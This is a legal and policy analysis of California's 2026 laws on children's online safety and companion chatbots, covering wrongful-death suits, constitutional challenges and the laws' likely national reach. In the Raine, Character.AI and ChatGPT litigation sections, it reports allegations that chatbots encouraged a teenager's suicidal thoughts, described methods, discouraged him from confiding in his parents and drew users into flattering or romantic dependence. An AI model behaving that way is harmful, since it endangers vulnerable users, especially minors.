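In suicide cases, both duty and causation are hard to establish. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's pastoral counselors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. A chatbot company could compare itself to those counselors. The families answer that they are suing over a product's design, and that manufacturers have long owed a duty to the people who use their products.

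A plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm. A California appeals court held in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) that a suicide can break the chain of causation if the person understood the act and could have controlled the impulse, but not if the defendant's negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. That link is hard to prove after a death, especially when the person had been depressed for years, had troubles at school or at home, and had looked up methods elsewhere.

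AB 316, a 2025 law that took effect in January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A chatbot operator sued over a death, for example, cannot argue that the chatbot chose its own words. It can still argue that those words did not cause the death, that the death was unforeseeable, or that someone else was to blame.

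Chat records will often be the best evidence. California generally gives minors until two years after they turn 18 to sue over a personal injury, so a child hurt at 12 could sue at 19. SB 1119 only requires operators to keep the relevant conversations for three years, so the evidence may be gone if a family waits to sue.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, four months after their son died at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. SB 243 was not yet in force, so the case depends on older law. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, which requires proof of a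 defective product but not of carelessness. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a practical safeguard existed.

OpenAI mainly disputes causation. In a November 2025 filing, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). His history is a serious obstacle for his parents. The referrals are more ambiguous, because they show that the safeguard partly worked but also suggest that the system repeatedly detected danger while the conversations continued.

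On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the case with 11 others in the San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases, including any further challenges to the complaints, until a new judge took over. In their request for coordination, lawyers for other families blamed ChatGPT's lasting memory, human-like manner, flattery and constant availability. SB 1119 now restricts most of these features for children, but that does not prove they were defective in 2025.

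The litigation has grown since then. At a hearing in late July, plaintiffs' lawyers said they expected the number of suits to rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The judge was still planning how the cases would proceed, and they could last for years. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the Raines and other families, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes five private complaints against OpenAI, including these three, and suits by eight state attorneys general.

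A federal case may produce rulings sooner. It concerns the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, an adult ChatGPT user who killed his mother. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the suit while a state case over the killing went ahead, the Daily Journal (2026) reported. Both suits include negligence and strict liability claims.

### The Character.AI cases

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida. She sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become emotionally and sexually involved with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words.

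In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims over the app's design. The ruling encouraged later plaintiffs. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

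### The first individual social media verdict

Social media cases have gone further. Hundreds of suits against Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok are before Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. In the first individual case to reach a verdict, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded the plaintiff $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before trial. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says the trial ended in January 2026, but the news report it cites is from late March. On June 9, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The next test case was due to begin in July.

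Meta takes in $6 million about every 16 minutes, so a single verdict of that size barely affects it. If 500 plaintiffs won the same amount, the total would be $3 billion. Juries may decide other cases differently, since plaintiffs' histories and use of the platforms vary. New Mexico's attorney general won a separate $375 million verdict against Meta, but because the state brought that suit, the amount doesn't show what a family can recover.

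Kuhl ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not "products" under product liability law, and the cases went ahead on negligence instead. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases takes the same view of chatbots, the Raines would lose their strict liability claim and have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

### One injury, several claims

Suppose that in October 2027 a 15-year-old boy tells a companion chatbot 20 times that he wants to die. His phone has sent the correct age signal. The operator has no working crisis protocol. The chatbot never refers him to a helpline, and it tells him that his parents would not understand. He takes an overdose and survives. His treatment costs $60,000, and a jury values his pain and distress at $240,000, for a total of $300,000.

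The table is based on the assumptions that the boy proves causation, that the court counts each occasion as a violation, and that "actual damages" include his distress. The last column covers a different case, in which he is upset for a few days but has no physical injury, expenses or serious distress.

| Claim | Overdose | Mild distress |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | $300,000 plus attorney's fees | Up to $20,000 plus attorney's fees, if the distress is an injury in fact |
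| SB 1119 | $300,000 plus attorney's fees | Nothing |
| Ordinary negligence | $300,000, normally without attorney's fees | Probably nothing |
| Negligence with AB 2, if the chatbot is part of a large social media platform | $900,000, normally without attorney's fees | Probably nothing |

He could plead several of these claims together but could not collect the same $300,000 more than once. He might also recover punitive damages on the negligence claim if he had clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. SB 1119's list of remedies does not mention punitive damages.

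AB 2 would not cover a standalone chatbot app, because its definition of a social media platform requires users to connect with one another. Oddly, a company could therefore pay three times as much for negligence involving a chatbot inside a large social network as for the same negligence involving a standalone app.

If the boy had died, his parents could bring a wrongful-death claim for their own loss, and his estate could pursue claims he had before he died. SB 1119 lets a parent sue "on behalf of that child" but does not mention death, which is surprising because the law is named after Adam Raine.

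### Would private suits make children safer?

The main argument for private suits is that prosecutors cannot pursue every case, especially without guaranteed new funding. A family already has the child's account and can use a lawsuit to demand the company's internal documents. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote AB 2, also expects larger awards to deter companies: "They will change their design when it hurts them in the wallet" (KALW, *Bill aims to increase penalties for social media abuse of minors*, 2026).

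An earlier version of Lowenthal's proposal, AB 3172, failed in the Senate in 2024 even after lawmakers had limited it to suits by public prosecutors. AB 2 passed although it restored private claims.

Opponents of AB 2 argued that a platform could be liable for harming a minor even if it did not know the user's age. They expected platforms to respond by checking everyone's age or barring minors. The committee replied that the bill imposes no new liability, because platforms already owe their users ordinary care. That is legally correct, but tripling the damages still gives companies more reason to avoid young users. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, added that isolated teenagers could lose a source of support and that research had not established a direct causal link between social media and poor mental health. The argument about research is weaker against a private suit,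 because the plaintiff has to prove what happened to one child.

The worry about opportunistic claims applies most to SB 243. If 100,000 people joined a class action over one missing notice, the minimum damages would total $100 million, although each person would need an injury in fact. SB 1119's thresholds should keep most minor complaints out of court, but they would also leave some real but modest injuries without a remedy. AB 2 gives lawyers little reason to bring weak cases, since they must prove negligence and cannot recover their fees from the platform.

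### Arbitration clauses

The terms of many online services require users to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often ban class actions. Arbitration can be quicker, but there is no jury and the outcome is usually confidential, so one family's case does little to help other families.

Unlike adults, children can cancel most contracts, including agreements to arbitrate. But a company may argue that a child who keeps using the service has accepted its terms. AB 2246's rule on design features could let a child void an arbitration clause that a parent accepted. Parents who never agreed to the terms can also argue that their own wrongful-death claim belongs in court.

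AB 2 voids any waiver of its damages, so a platform could not use its terms to cap them at a few hundred dollars. That probably would not invalidate an arbitration clause, because the clause changes who decides the case and leaves the damages intact. The Federal Arbitration Act also overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements, and companies may cite it to challenge the use of AB 2246 against arbitration clauses. SB 243 and SB 1119 do not ban waivers, so an adult suing under SB 243 is more likely than a child to end up in arbitration. Prosecutors are not parties to these agreements and can still go to court.

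## Could the courts block these laws?

Courts could block parts of the package but are unlikely to strike down all of it. The first lawsuits challenge AB 1709, the law on addictive features. On November 4, 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok each sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court to stop him from enforcing it against their services. Google and Meta filed in the Northern District of California and TikTok in the Central District, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December, and no one appears to have sued yet over SB 1119, the chatbot law.

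All three companies rely on the First Amendment and Section 230. Google stresses that parents get no say, and TikTok stresses that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. In its complaint, quoted by Lecher, Meta accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech." According to EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*, the suits mostly repeat arguments that a federal judge rejected in August. EPIC is on California's side, but the cases do overlap, since the August ruling concerned SB 976, which defines an addictive feed in the same way.

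### Why the first challenge to SB 976 mostly failed

A company can challenge a law as it applies to its own service, or bring a facial challenge, arguing that the law is invalid for everyone. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stressed that facial challenges are hard to win. The challenger has to show everything the law covers, and then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

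NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, could not do this for SB 976. It has more than 100 members but named only six platforms it thought the act covered, and explained in detail how only three of them worked. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Nelson, writing for the Ninth Circuit, wondered whether the act also reached sites such as ESPN and chess.com. He conceded that the Supreme Court's standard may be unrealistic to meet. NetChoice also could not sue over feeds on its members' behalf, because each feed works differently and a court would need evidence from each company.

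The court did block one rule, which hid a post's "like" count from minors. Because the rule stopped platforms from communicating a particular fact, the court treated it as a restriction on the content of speech. Such restrictions face strict scrutiny, which requires the state to use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. California could have encouraged voluntary filters or educated families instead.

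A requirement that minors' accounts be private by default survived because it applies regardless of a post's content. Content-neutral rules like this face intermediate scrutiny, a less strict test under which a rule must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

California's strategy of regulating features instead of content helps its laws withstand legal challenges, but does not guarantee that they will. The rule on hiding "like" counts regulates a feature, and it still failed in court.

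### Are personalized feeds speech?

Google, Meta and TikTok sued individually over SB 976 in November 2025, after the Ninth Circuit ruled that NetChoice could not sue on their behalf. TikTok argued that the state can no more dictate its choices than "tell a newspaper which articles to present," according to Courthouse News.

Judge Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, disagreed. He separated two stages in how the platforms build a feed. First, they remove or demote material that breaks their rules, such as hate speech. This can be expression, because people at the company have decided what they disapprove of. Then software predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and combines these predictions into a ranking. Davila found no message in this second stage. For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because its software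 predicts that they will keep watching, not because the company has decided that cats are good.

The companies said the two stages were inseparable and that employees make editorial decisions throughout. Davila replied that human involvement cannot turn a feed without a message into expression. This reasoning is vulnerable on appeal because the Ninth Circuit had said that the more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive. An engineer who decides to favor long-term satisfaction over clicks is arguably giving such a direction. In Davila's favor, the majority in *Moody* expressly left open whether the First Amendment protects feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

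Teenagers also have First Amendment rights. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) sets out EFF's argument that SB 976 unlawfully stops teenagers from receiving recommended posts. Davila answered that they can still search for anything on the platform. Search is a poor substitute for recommendations when teenagers don't yet know what to look for, particularly among YouTube's 20 billion videos, but the law leaves every video available.

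Davila also refused to block the feed rules while the companies appeal, because they had not shown that complying would cause irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). California can therefore enforce the rules for now, though he noted that further evidence could still show they are unconstitutional.

If the Ninth Circuit agrees that the feeds are not expression, AB 1709's feed limits should survive too. If it disagrees, AB 1709 will be harder to defend than SB 976, because parents cannot opt out of it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. AB 1709 may also lead platforms to delete teenagers' accounts, and those teenagers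 would lose the search function that Davila relied on. California would reply that the platforms chose to delete the accounts when they could have offered a plainer feed.

Autoplay looks easier to regulate because the rule concerns how a video starts rather than which video plays. According to The Dispute Index's summary of Google's complaint, the company challenges the autoplay rule only under Section 230 and makes its First Amendment claim only about the feed.

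A Florida ruling helps California, though the Ninth Circuit does not have to follow it. Florida's 2024 law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms with features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. In November 2025, a divided panel of the Eleventh Circuit let the state enforce the law during an appeal. The majority considered the law content-neutral because it applies to platforms based on their features, and thought it would probably pass intermediate scrutiny.

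### Can the state require age checks?

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The Court reasoned that Texas may keep minors from seeing material that is obscene for them, and that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the burden on adults incidental.

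California can cite *Paxton* to show that age checks are not inherently unconstitutional. But the decision depended on minors having no right to see the material. They do have a right to see most of what is on Instagram or YouTube, so a court could limit *Paxton* to pornography.

Other rulings have been mixed. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent on social media while a lawsuit continued, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that would have made app stores verify every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloaded an app. He compared it to making bookstores check every customer's age. Texas appealed.

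California's Digital Age Assurance Act is much milder than the Texas law. It accepts a birthdate without checking it, requires no parental consent and blocks no downloads. The lack of verification lets children lie about their age, but it also makes the law easier to defend in court.

SB 976's own age checks are more vulnerable because they must be accurate and cannot rely on the age a user gives. The Ninth Circuit declined to rule on them in 2025 because a challenge was premature, but that reason weakens once the requirement takes effect in January. The trial court had found that platforms could estimate ages in the background without asking users for anything. The burden on adults will be small if that proves true, but much larger if most services end up asking for documents or face scans.

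SB 1119 and AB 2246 also let a company avoid estimating users' ages if it protects every user as a child. The same option helped the 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in March 2026, when the Ninth Circuit noted it in lifting the block on that act's age-estimation rule.

### Are a chatbot's replies speech?

No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the Character.AI case over Sewell Setzer's death, the trial judge declined at an early stage to treat it as speech, and the case settled before a higher court could review that decision.

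Courts seem more likely than not to eventually extend First Amendment protection to at least some chatbot output, such as answers about history or politics. People read a chatbot's replies for their meaning, and its developer trains it to favor some kinds of answers over others. Readers also have a right to receive information, which might not depend on whether the source has rights of its own. The argument against protection is that nobody at the company writes or approves the replies. Software predicts the words, much as a feed predicts what will hold a user's attention.

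That would put SB 1119's list of prohibited outputs at risk. A rule against "excessive praise" or simulated romance depends entirely on what the chatbot says, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. California could cite its interest in preventing suicides and emotional dependence, but it would have to explain why parental controls and warnings were not enough. *Brown* also suggests that courts will want direct evidence of harm to children, but much of the evidence behind SB 1119 consists of lawsuits and studies of adults.

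Some of the prohibitions would survive a First Amendment challenge. The amendment does not protect obscenity or help with committing a crime, and the state may stop a company from deceiving customers about whether they are talking to a human. The rule on suicide is less straightforward, because in 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on "encouraging" suicide but upheld one on assisting it. California's rule is narrower in one respect, since it applies only to a company's product and to users under 18.

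The default settings are more likely to survive a court challenge, except the one for push notifications. The limits on session length and memory apply whatever the conversation is about, and a parent with a linked account can change them. SB 1119 also turns off push notifications by default, but Davila blocked SB 976's limits on notifications in 2024. California did not appeal that part of his ruling, and a chatbot company challenging SB 1119 would almost certainly cite it.

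### Forced assessments and warnings

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. The 2022 Design Code Act required impact assessments, in which companies had to judge, before launch, whether a service could expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give the state their opinions about controversial material and pushed them to censor it.

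Lawmakers dropped the assessments from AB 2246, then required something similar of chatbot operators in SB 1119. The state can argue that SB 1119 is different because it concerns the risks of a company's own product, not articles or videos that other people made. It can also argue that the law covers defined harms such as foreseeable physical injury, much like ordinary safety tests for cars or drugs. That comparison is weaker, though, when the "defect" is something a chatbot might say. Keeping the assessment private may not protect it in court either, since the 2022 assessments were also confidential. The duty to assess emotional harm is probably the part most vulnerable to a challenge, and the audits depend partly on the same assessments.

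Courts could also block warning labels. In October 2026, NetChoice challenged AB 56, the 2025 law requiring health warnings on social media. Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law* describes the suit as an objection to being forced to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government. Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado. Courts usually allow required commercial disclosures if they are factual and uncontroversial, but experts disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. SB 1119's notice that a chatbot is AI is much safer legally because nobody disputes that fact.

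### Are the rules too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it is so open-ended that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts are stricter about this when a law affects speech.

On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit found several rules in the 2022 act probably too vague. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the rules relied on terms such as "materially detrimental," "well-being" and the "best interests of children." California argued that family courts apply the "best interests" standard every day. The judges replied that a family court considers one child at a time, while a company must predict what would be good for millions. Cooley, which represents technology companies, also reports that the court lifted the block on most of the act, including the rules on default privacy settings and child-friendly terms.

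AB 2246 largely avoids the terms that failed in court. It lists the purposes for which a company may use children's data and keeps the privacy defaults that the court had allowed. Its duty to take "reasonable steps" against severe emotional harm is less certain to survive, because a company still has to predict how children in general will react. The state can reply that courts in negligence cases have long considered what a reasonable person would foresee. AB 2246 also specifies that companies need not monitor posts or restrict lawful speech, which makes the duty less of a threat to free speech.

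The definition of an addictive feed has already survived a vagueness challenge. NetChoice called "addictive" pejorative and standardless, but Nelson pointed out that the statute defines the term by how the feed works. Close cases do not make a law vague as long as its criteria are clear. AB 1709 adds the phrase "psychologically exploitative", which is less precise and could revive the argument unless courts read it as merely describing feeds and autoplay.

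SB 1119's rule on "excessive praise" is more vulnerable to a legal challenge. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether a compliment was disproportionate, and no agency has the power to settle the question by regulation. Because the duty is to take "reasonable measures", companies aren't liable for a single misjudged reply, but they still don't know what to train a chatbot to avoid.

### Section 230

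Section 230 prevents states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Platforms argue that recommending posts is what publishers do. The Ninth Circuit gave them some support in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), which treated recommendations and notifications as tools for spreading users' posts and upheld the dismissal of a suit over them.

California replies that AB 1709 regulates design. A platform can comply without reading, removing or editing posts. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rules on rental bookings partly because they did not require websites to monitor what users had posted.

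The platforms' two main arguments are also hard to reconcile. They claim First Amendment protection for a feed as their own expression, but Section 230 protection for it as other people's information. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. A platform can make both arguments, and some judges accept that an editor's selection can be expression even though others wrote the articles, but winning the First Amendment argument makes the Section 230 argument harder to win.

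How far Section 230 protects design features remains unsettled, even after Meta's appeal to the Ninth Circuit in the states' case against it. The trial judge had held that Section 230 protected some of Meta's design features. The State AGs' *States Answer Brief* (2025) argued that the judge was wrong because the states were not suing Meta as a publisher. On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit said that it lacked jurisdiction over the appeal at that stage. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court ruled that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not prevent a lawsuit.

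AB 1946 conflicts most directly with Section 230, although it may be the least controversial law in the package. It requires platforms to block reported abuse images that users posted, and removing posts is the kind of publishing decision Section 230 protects. In *Doe v. X Corp.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected claims that Twitter had failed to remove abuse material but allowed a claim that its reporting tool was defective. On that reasoning, California can probably require a usable reporting tool, but a court might strike down the 48-hour blocking deadline. The federal Take It Down Act would still require removal within 48 hours in many of the same cases.

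Section 230 is unlikely to help chatbot operators much, because it covers information from "another" provider and a chatbot's own system composes its replies. An operator might still invoke it when a chatbot merely repeats a passage from someone else's website.

### Federal privacy law and interstate commerce

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It overrides state rules that are "inconsistent" with it. NetChoice has argued that California's design code is inconsistent because the code covers more services and older children than COPPA does.

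In *Jones v. Google* (2023), the Ninth Circuit read the word "inconsistent" in COPPA narrowly and held that states may add remedies for conduct that COPPA already prohibits. *Jones* did not concern rules stricter than COPPA, so it does not settle whether states may adopt them. State rules for teenagers seem safe because COPPA does not cover teenagers. A conflict is easier to imagine for younger children, if AB 2246 prohibits a use of their data that COPPA would allow with a parent's consent. The March 2026 decision did not resolve NetChoice's arguments about COPPA.

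The Constitution also limits states' power to burden interstate commerce. Companies can argue that California is in effect designing products for the whole country, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes that argument hard to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, though almost all the pork eaten there comes from other states. Farmers argued that the ban controlled how people raised pigs elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has large effects outside the state. The constitutional limit is mainly aimed at laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses.

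The 2026 laws treat Californian and out-of-state companies alike, and many of the companies they affect most are based in California. A majority of the justices in *Ross* still allowed challenges to laws whose burden on commerce clearly exceeds their local benefits. A small app developer might bring such a challenge, but a company that can identify its California users can limit its changes to them. The toy ban is especially similar to the law in *Ross* because it too restricts what people may sell in the state.

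### Which parts are exposed?

The ratings below combine the rulings so far with the arguments that companies are likely to make.

| Provision | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feed limits (AB 1709) | Exposed | Survive under Davila's reasoning, but the Ninth Circuit could reverse it, and parents cannot opt out |
| Autoplay ban (AB 1709) | Fairly secure | Applies whatever the video says, though Section 230 is a risk |
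| Age signal (Digital Age Assurance Act) | Fairly secure | Requires no proof of age and blocks nothing |
| Stricter age checks (SB 976) | Uncertain | Depends on the final rules and the burden on adults |
| Bans on praise, romance and claims of emotion (SB 1119) | Exposed | Restrict content if chatbot replies are speech, and partly vague |
| Risk assessments (SB 1119) | Exposed | Resemble the assessments that failed in 2024 |
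| Notifications off by default (SB 1119) | Exposed | Davila blocked similar limits in SB 976 |
| Crisis protocol and AI notices (SB 1119) | Secure | Require a safety procedure and undisputed facts |
| Privacy defaults and data limits (AB 2246) | Fairly secure | Avoid most of the terms that failed |
| Duty to prevent harm (AB 2246) | Uncertain | Severe emotional harm is hard to predict for children as a group |
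| Toy ban (SB 867) | Fairly secure | Regulates the sale of a physical product, but a total ban could be hard to defend if a toy's replies are speech |
| Reporting tool for abuse material (AB 1946) | Secure | Does not make the platform liable as a publisher |
| Duty to block abuse material (AB 1946) | Exposed | Conflicts with Section 230 |
| Higher damages for negligence (AB 2) | Secure | Adds money to existing claims, which Section 230 may still limit case by case |

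SB 1276 is also exposed if prosecutors apply it to images of children who do not exist, because of *Ashcroft*.

A ruling against one provision would not normally invalidate the rest of a statute. California courts keep the valid parts if those parts make sense alone and the legislature would have passed them without the invalid one. The Ninth Circuit applied this test when it removed the "like" count rule from SB 976 and left the other settings in place.

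If the courts struck down every vulnerable provision, chatbot operators would still have to check users' ages or apply the child protections to everyone, follow a crisis protocol, tell children that they are talking to AI, limit session times and restrict the use of children's data. They would have much more freedom over a chatbot's personality. Platforms could show teenagers personalized feeds again, but autoplay would stay off for users under 16. The toy ban and the age signal would remain, and injured children could still sue.

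A victory for Google, Meta and TikTok might not help their competitors at first. Each company is asking the court to protect only its own services, so Snap or Reddit would probably have to bring its own case or persuade California not to enforce the law.

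## Will companies apply California's rules across the country?

Companies will probably extend some of California's rules to the whole country, mainly those that are cheap to extend or hard to confine to one state. These probably include crisis safeguards for chatbots but not limits on personalized feeds, because platforms earn money from those feeds. The evidence is thin because most of the duties have not begun. So far, Apple and Google have turned on mandatory age signals only in particular states and countries, and Meta's largest national changes come from a lawsuit it settled two weeks before Newsom signed the package.

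### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel described the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). When a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, companies have to meet it to keep selling there. Once a company has paid for the change, it may sell the same product everywhere. It may also ask other governments to adopt the same rule, so that its competitors bear the same cost. Vogel contrasted this with the "Delaware effect," in which governments loosen their rules to attract business.

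Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, developed a similar theory about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argued that one market's rules spread through companies' own choices when five conditions hold:

- **Market size:** companies would lose too much by giving up the market.
- **Regulatory capacity:** the government has the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
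- **Strict rules:** the rules are tougher than those elsewhere, so a company that meets them usually meets the others too.
- **Inelastic targets:** the rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they live, while investors can shift their money abroad.
- **Non-divisibility:** making one version for every market costs less than making several.

Bradford treats copying by legislatures as a separate process.

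California has about 39 million people, just under 12% of the US population, and produces about 14% of the country's economic output. Few consumer companies would give up a market that large. But 88% of Americans live elsewhere, so a company that dislikes a California rule can gain a lot by keeping its old product in other states.

To decide whether to apply a California rule nationwide, a company has to compare the revenue it would lose in other states with the cost of running a separate Californian version. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 10 million US users under 16, of whom 1.2 million live in California, and earns $20 more per user each year from a personalized feed than from a plain one. Removing the personalized feed would cost it $24 million a year in California or $200 million nationwide. The platform would make more money with a separate Californian version unless running one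 cost more than $176 million a year. A helpline referral costs almost no revenue, so even a small engineering saving would favor a single national version.

### Four earlier Californian rules

Vehicle emissions standards are the best-known example of California's rules spreading to other states, but their spread depended on an unusual federal law. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but California can obtain a federal waiver. Other states may then adopt standards identical to California's, and more than a dozen have. Market pressure alone had less effect, and for years carmakers built one version of many models for California and another for the other 49 states. The arrangement is also fragile. In June 2025, President Trump signed resolutions revoking several of California's waivers, and California sued.

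No similar law covers children's online safety, so a state that wants to regulate chatbots can write its own rules without choosing between California's version and a federal one. Companies could then face many different standards, and a company that has already built software to handle them can add California's rules at little extra cost.

Furniture provides stronger evidence that California's rules can spread through the market. From 1975, California required the foam in upholstered furniture to resist a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers passed the test by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Stapleton and colleagues (2012), in *Novel and High Volume Use Flame Retardants in US Couches*, tested foam from 102 couches bought in the United States between 1985 and 2010. They found flame retardants in 85% of them, although no federal law required the chemicals in home furniture.

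Researchers then linked some of these chemicals to health risks. California replaced the open-flame test with a smoldering test that manufacturers could pass without the chemicals, and in 2020 Congress made the new test a national standard. A California rule can therefore spread before anyone knows whether it does more good than harm. The same could happen with SB 1119's daily time limits, which lawmakers adopted without citing a study.

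California's SB 327, passed in 2018, addressed the shared default passwords that made cameras and other connected devices easy to hack. Since January 2020, manufacturers whose devices use a built-in password have generally had to give each device a unique one or make the owner create a new one. A manufacturer that sells nationwide has little reason to set weaker passwords on devices for other states. A national effect is therefore plausible, but it is hard to measure because Oregon's similar law took effect on the same day and Britain banned universal default passwords in 2024.

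Privacy rights spread less consistently. Before the California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020, Microsoft promised to extend the act's core rights to all its US customers. Other companies offered rights such as deletion only to Californians, and Facebook created a "Limited Data Use" setting for advertisers that applied to people in California. Companies can ask users where they live before accepting a request, so the law's reach outside California depended largely on what each company preferred.

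### How the 2026 duties compare

The state's market size is the same for every duty in the package, but the other four conditions vary.

| Duty | Capacity to enforce it | Stricter than elsewhere? | Can companies withdraw? | Costly to split by state? | Likely reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age signals | Attorney General only | No, since Utah, Texas and Louisiana adopted tougher laws | Hardly | No | California and other states with such laws |
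| Chatbot crisis protocol | Public prosecutors and families | Partly | Yes, by barring minors | Somewhat | Probably national |
| Chatbot time limits and memory settings | Public prosecutors and families | Yes | Yes, by barring minors | No | Uncertain |
| Limits on flattery and simulated romance | Public prosecutors and families | Yes | Yes, by barring minors | Often | Probably national for general assistants |
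| No personalized feed or autoplay under 16 | Public prosecutors, with high penalties | Yes, compared with most states | Yes, by barring users under 16 | No | Mostly California |
| AI toy ban | No named public enforcer | Yes | Yes, by not selling there | No for online sales, more so for shops | Depends on retailers |

California's regulatory capacity is weak relative to the size of its market. No agency can write rules under SB 1119, and the Attorney General has no guaranteed new funding. European regulators, by contrast, can investigate and fine a platform without first suing it. A company that expects little enforcement has less reason to redesign its product, in California or elsewhere.

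The age signal does not fit Bradford's theory well because it is too lenient. A company looking for one national design would start with the states that require proof of age and a parent's approval, because accepting an unchecked birthdate would not satisfy those states.

Bradford's condition about targets also applies differently to children's services. A company cannot move California's teenagers to another state, but it can refuse to serve them and so avoid most of the duties. If companies refused to serve teenagers nationwide, California would have changed the market without spreading its safeguards.

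Couches that passed California's furniture test were legal in every state, so a manufacturer could make one version for the whole country. Under the toy ban, no toy with a chatbot can comply, so makers that want to keep selling such toys have to do so outside California. An online shop can block deliveries to California addresses, but a chain that sends the same stock to all its shops may find it simpler to drop the product.

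### Settings and trained behavior

Companies can easily use software to apply many of these rules only in California. An app can estimate a user's location from an internet address, a billing address or the region of an app store account. It can then start a one-hour timer or turn off push notifications only for users in California who are under 18. These location estimates can be wrong, particularly for travelers and people who disguise their internet address, but a cautious company can apply the California settings whenever it is unsure.

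The way a chatbot talks is harder to vary by state. Training adjusts a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that together shape its tendency to flatter users or claim to have feelings. A company usually can't change that behavior for California by adjusting a single weight. Training and testing a second model would be expensive, and the company would have to repeat much of the work with every update.

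Companies have cheaper methods than training. They can add hidden instructions before each conversation, telling the model that the user is a child and that it should avoid romance. They can also use separate software to block forbidden replies. Both methods can vary by state. But they may be less reliable than training, because the instructions have to counteract the model's existing habits.

It makes more sense for companies to vary a chatbot's behavior by the user's age than by state. Once a company has trained its model to behave differently with a 14-year-old, it can use the same behavior in Ohio as in California. The maker of a general assistant such as ChatGPT gains little from letting it flirt with teenagers in other states. A company that sells companionship might lose many of its users if its characters stopped expressing affection, so it has a stronger reason to keep a separate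 version for California.

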